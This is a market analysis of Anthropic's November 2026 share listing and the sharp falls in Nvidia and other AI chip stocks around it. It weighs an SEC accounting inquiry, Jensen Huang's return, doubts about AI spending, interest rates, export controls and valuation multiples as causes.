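Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on the evening of 18 November. They opened the next day at $111.50 and soon reached $115.10. Within about half an hour of the opening they had fallen to about $97, and they closed at $97.17, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reported.

Anthropic's shares fell as low as $83.05 on the second day, according to *Anthropic Stock Came Within 5 Cents of Its $83 IPO Price* (Phillips, 2026). They closed at $88.91, down 8.5%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Phillips gives a close of $88.30, but only $88.91 matches the 8.5% fall.

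Investors who received shares at $83 were still up 7% after two days, while those who bought at the opening price had lost 20%. Facebook's shares did worse in 2012, closing their second day 10% below the offer price.

Anthropic raised $119.5 billion in total, according to *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026). Reports just before the sale put the company's value at $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion, so new investors were buying about 8% of it.

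Anthropic's listing may have hurt Nvidia's shares more than Nvidia's results helped the listing. Mark Hackett, chief market strategist at the investment company Nationwide, told Axios that the listing "quickly turned into a sentiment inflection point" and that Anthropic's fall dragged down other AI shares. Nvidia's results should have helped the listing, since they showed that companies were still spending heavily on AI computing. Oreskovic expected them to help Anthropic get a price at the higher end of its range.

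### Did investors sell Nvidia to buy Anthropic?

To buy shares in a listing as large as Anthropic's, fund managers with little spare cash would have needed to sell other holdings. Nvidia was an obvious choice because many of them owned a lot of it and it was easy to sell.

Such sales were probably too small to explain much of the fall. If investors raised the whole $119.5 billion by selling other shares, and a tenth of what they sold was Nvidia, they sold about $12 billion of it, compared with the roughly $25 billion traded on an ordinary day. Spread over several days, those sales could have lowered the price a little, but they are unlikely to have removed $900 billion of market value.

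The timing also doesn't fit the idea that investors sold Nvidia to buy Anthropic. US share sales normally settle after one business day, so investors who needed the cash would have sold Nvidia mainly before and on Anthropic's first day of trading. Nvidia's largest loss came on the second day, when Anthropic's shares were also falling.

This explanation could still account for part of the small losses on the 18th and 19th.

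### The SEC report and the rest of the market

Nvidia's shares were already down more than 6% on 20 November before Reuters published its report. At least $8.75 of the day's $20.45 loss came before the report, which could explain only the later fall of up to another 8.5%. Phillips's headline about a 12% plunge "after" the report wrongly suggests that the report caused the whole fall.

Investors also knew about the inquiry already, because The Wall Street Journal had revealed it on 17 November. Nvidia's shares rose in late trading that evening. Reuters added that the SEC was looking at accounting. That detail could justify a further fall, because investors can't value profits they don't trust, but it was a smaller surprise than the inquiry.

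Other companies' shares are a good test of how much the news about Nvidia mattered. The table compares the two worst days. The figures for 20 November come from Huxiu's *美股崩了，英伟达暴跌超14%* (2026), a Chinese report on the sell-off. Those for 4 December come from the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) and are from an hour before the close.

| | 20 November | 4 December |
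|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | -14.1% | -8.1% |
| AMD | -13.3% | -7.8% |
| Broadcom | -12.9% | -8.1% |
| CoreWeave | -12.2% | -12% |
| Nasdaq Composite | -5.3% | -2.4% |
| S&P 500 | -3.7% | -1.5% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | -1.9% | -0.7% |

On 20 November Nvidia fell 3.4 percentage points more than the Philadelphia index of chip shares, which lost 10.7%, but less than one point more than AMD. Memory makers such as Micron (down 13.9%) and SK Hynix (down 13.1%) fell almost as far as Nvidia. This suggests that investors were worried about more than Nvidia's accounts, since AMD sells competing products and should otherwise have held up well or even gained.

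Bad news about Nvidia can also hurt other chip companies. If Nvidia's sales turned out to be overstated, investors would have to lower their estimates of demand for all AI chips, so the comparison doesn't rule out a larger effect from the SEC report. But Nvidia's early losses that day make a wider cause more likely.

The news about OpenAI's revenue probably did more damage to the shares than Nvidia's missed filing deadline. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) led with the news that Nvidia would probably file late, which the news site Semafor published on the morning of 4 December. But before New York opened, the Wall Street Journal had also reported that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets for the fourth quarter. That report helped turn a 15% gain in the shares of SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, into a 7% loss by the end of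 trading in Tokyo. A late filing directly affects only Nvidia, yet AMD and Broadcom fell by almost the same amount as Nvidia. Weak revenue at OpenAI threatens all three, as well as CoreWeave.

### What Huang was worth to investors

Huang's return is the clearest test of the leadership explanation, because the shares opened 32% higher moments after the announcement. Huamani and Madhani reported an opening price of $165.57. The rise added almost $1 trillion to Nvidia's market value. No result or forecast that autumn had moved the price nearly as much.

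The $1 trillion is too high as an estimate of what investors thought Huang himself was worth. President Trump had told the company that his administration saw no national security problem with Huang, so investors may also have concluded from the announcement that severe action against Nvidia was less likely. Some rebound on Monday would have been normal anyway after Friday's 14% fall.

The gain also faded quickly, with about two-thirds of it gone by 4 December even though Huang was still chief executive. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital, said investors had "basically decided to give Jensen a pass" but that lawmakers and regulators had not, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). On that view, Huang's return solved one problem but left Nvidia with a chief executive who attracted political attacks.

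In late November, S&P Global Ratings put Nvidia's credit rating on watch for a possible downgrade because Huang's departure and return had exposed weaknesses in the company's management and board, Inquisitr reported. A lower rating would make Nvidia's guarantees less useful to customers.

A rough calculation suggests that about a quarter of Nvidia's fall from its record was specific to the company. From 6 October to 20 November, Nvidia lost 47.5% and the Nasdaq 17.9%, according to Bomey. On 20 November the chip index fell about twice as far as the Nasdaq. If that ratio held for the whole period, a typical chip share would have lost about 36%, which is 11 or 12 percentage points less than Nvidia lost.

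The opening price on 23 November gives a higher figure of 35%, as the shares recovered $40 of the $114 they had lost. Some of that was probably an ordinary rebound, but the inquiries were still open, so the price also still reflected some of the damage from Nvidia's own problems. It seems reasonable to attribute a quarter to a third of the loss to those problems and the rest to a wider fall in AI and chip shares.

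### Doubts about AI spending

The wider fall is consistent with investors doubting that spending on AI would pay off. On 20 November the largest losses were among companies that depend heavily on new data centres. Nebius and the storage maker SanDisk each lost 16.1%, while the Dow, which has fewer technology companies, lost 1.9%. On 4 December the losses were again concentrated in AI companies, which were large enough to pull the S&P 500 down even though more of its companies rose than fell.

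Nvidia's results couldn't do much to settle these doubts, and record sales can even increase them, because customers have to recover a larger sum.

Other news had added to the concern. According to Bomey, voters backed moratoriums on data centres in the November elections, creating another obstacle to construction. Huxiu also pointed to Broadcom's offer of up to $42 billion in financing support for Anthropic. Like Nvidia's guarantees, the offer raised the question of how much a customer could buy without its supplier's help.

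These doubts explain which companies' shares fell better than they explain why the shares fell on the 20th. Investors had worried about AI spending since at least October, and no comparable news about it appeared that day. The drop in Anthropic's shares from their opening price may have been the trigger, as Hackett argued. Investors had just seen people who bought shares in the most sought-after AI company lose money within hours.

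### Credit and interest rates

Higher interest rates lower the value of distant profits. A profit of $100 expected in ten years is worth about $61 today at an interest rate of 5% a year, and about $56 at 6%. Growing companies lose more value than others when rates rise because more of their profits lie far in the future. In late 2026 investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates in December to bring down inflation, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5.08% on 2 December.

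Interest rates may have held down AI shares over the autumn, but they don't explain the falls on the two worst days, because bond yields fell on both. On 20 November investors bought government bonds for safety, which pushed the ten-year yield down to 4.93%. On 4 December a weak jobs report lowered it from 5.07% to 5.01%. Shares in homebuilders rose that day, as they usually do when borrowing gets cheaper, while Nvidia fell about 8%.

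AI companies' borrowing costs can rise even as government yields fall, because lenders can charge risky companies more. CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to buy chips, fell about 12% on each day. Oracle, which had also borrowed to build data centres, reached its lowest share price in more than three years on 4 December. These falls fit a fear among investors that lenders were becoming more careful, but shareholders would also have sold both stocks if they expected less demand.

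### Export limits

The rule on renting chips to Chinese companies was public before Nvidia's results, and the shares still rose that evening. Nvidia's forecast already left out sales of AI processors to China, and the known cancellations after the rule came to no more than about 2% of a year's revenue. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that he didn't expect the policy on chip sales to China to change, according to Ma. Export limits therefore accounted for at most a small part of that day's fall.

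Export controls may have mattered more on 4 December. The day before, senators had questioned Huang about chips reaching China, and supporters of tighter controls had got their bills into the annual defence bill. But CoreWeave, which rents out chips rather than exporting them, fell further than Nvidia or AMD.

The larger risk for shareholders is an investigation that ends in penalties or in stricter rules on all of Nvidia's exports. Ellerbroek said the market was "struggling to price the importance of congressional anger". Investors can calculate the effect of losing a known amount of sales, but they have little basis for estimating what Congress might do.

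### What a price of $125.53 assumed

Investors often compare a share price with a year's earnings. Nvidia's adjusted earnings were $2.68 a share in the October quarter, or $10.72 at an annual rate. At $125.53, the shares cost 11.7 times the annual figure.

A simple formula gives the profit growth that this multiple implies. If profits grow at a steady rate forever and all go to shareholders, the growth rate equals the return investors want minus earnings as a percentage of the share price. Nvidia's earnings were 8.5% of its share price on 20 November, so if investors wanted a return of 10% a year, they were assuming growth of 1.5% a year.

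The table applies the same formula and the same earnings to four prices.

| Date | Price | Multiple of earnings | Growth assumed, at a 10% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | $239.24 | 22.3 | 5.5% a year |
| 20 November | $125.53 | 11.7 | 1.5% a year |
| 23 November, opening | $165.57 | 15.4 | 3.5% a year |
| 4 December | about $139 | 13.0 | 2.3% a year |

Growth of 1.5% is less than the 3.5% inflation that American consumers expected over the next year, so on this measure Nvidia's profits would shrink in real terms. If investors wanted a return of 12% a year instead of 10%, each growth rate in the table would be two percentage points higher.

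It is also unrealistic to assume steady growth for Nvidia, which forecast 75% growth in fiscal 2028. Operating income of about $488 billion that year, taxed at 17%, would leave roughly $16.70 a share. The share price on 20 November was only 7.5 times those implied earnings.

The price makes sense if investors expected earnings to rise sharply and then fall. For example, earnings could reach $16.70 a share in the next year, drop by 27% to about $12.10, and stay there forever. At a required return of 10%, those earnings are worth $125.53 a share today. Investors could believe Nvidia's forecast for fiscal 2028 and still pay no more than that if they thought earnings would peak that year.

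The share price would have been too high if profits fell more deeply. A year earlier, Nvidia reported quarterly earnings of $1.30 a share, or $5.20 at an annual rate. If profits returned to that level, the share price of $125.53 would be 24 times earnings. At the multiple of 11.7, the shares would be worth about $61.

Investors often pay low multiples for companies whose profits rise and fall sharply, such as memory makers, because they don't expect the best years to last. In November they valued Nvidia in much the same way. Cisco is a poor comparison on this point because its shares cost more than 100 times earnings at their peak in 2000, a price that depended on growth no company could have delivered. That price could collapse even while Cisco's profits held up, whereas Nvidia's price on 20 November depended much more on whether it could keep its current profits.

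### The buyers and the sellers

Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush called the fall on 20 November panic selling, according to Huxiu. He expected the large technology companies to spend about $1.5 trillion on capital projects in 2027, more than the $1.3 trillion that Colette Kress had cited for the five largest hyperscalers. If he is right, Nvidia's profits should keep rising for at least another year. But his forecast covers only 2027, and the share price depends more on what happens after that.

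Cathie Wood's firm ARK bought $90.8 million of Anthropic's shares. She said, "We're climbing a wall of worry," meaning that prices can rise while investors are anxious. The purchase was less than 0.1% of the $119.5 billion offering, so it is weak evidence of wider confidence.

Luke Lango, editor of the newsletter Innovation Investor, argued on 1 December that sellers were "running out of ammunition" because bad headlines no longer produced new lows. Nvidia fell about 8% three days later but closed about 11% above its 20 November price, so his observation about lows still held.

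Nvidia had $227.3 billion left for repurchases, enough to buy 7.5% of the company at $125.53 a share, compared with 3.9% at the record price. However, companies usually avoid new purchases when they hold important information that the public doesn't have, and the board's investigation was unfinished.

Investors could have reason to sell Nvidia's shares even if they thought well of its products. Bomey reported that Michael Monaghan, a partner at the fund company Founder ETFs, said the market was "selling first and asking questions later". That can be sensible when an investor can't measure a risk. A fund manager who holds a large stake through an accounting scandal may lose far more than the profit they would give up by selling too early. He Weiwen, a senior fellow at the Center for China and Globalization, told Global Times that a long inquiry could hurt Nvidia even if it found no major wrongdoing.

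Phillips warned that Nvidia's shares fell 81% in a year after the SEC examined its accounting in 2002. But the Nasdaq lost almost a third of its value that year as technology shares collapsed, so the case shows little about the effect of an inquiry alone.

DA Davidson analyst Gil Luria thought Nvidia had most likely missed its filing deadline because of extra disclosures following Huang's testimony, and that these disclosures would not be material. He said investors would worry more about a restatement of earlier results, because it could also change the outlook. A restatement would also undermine any estimate of the shares' value based on Nvidia's reported earnings.
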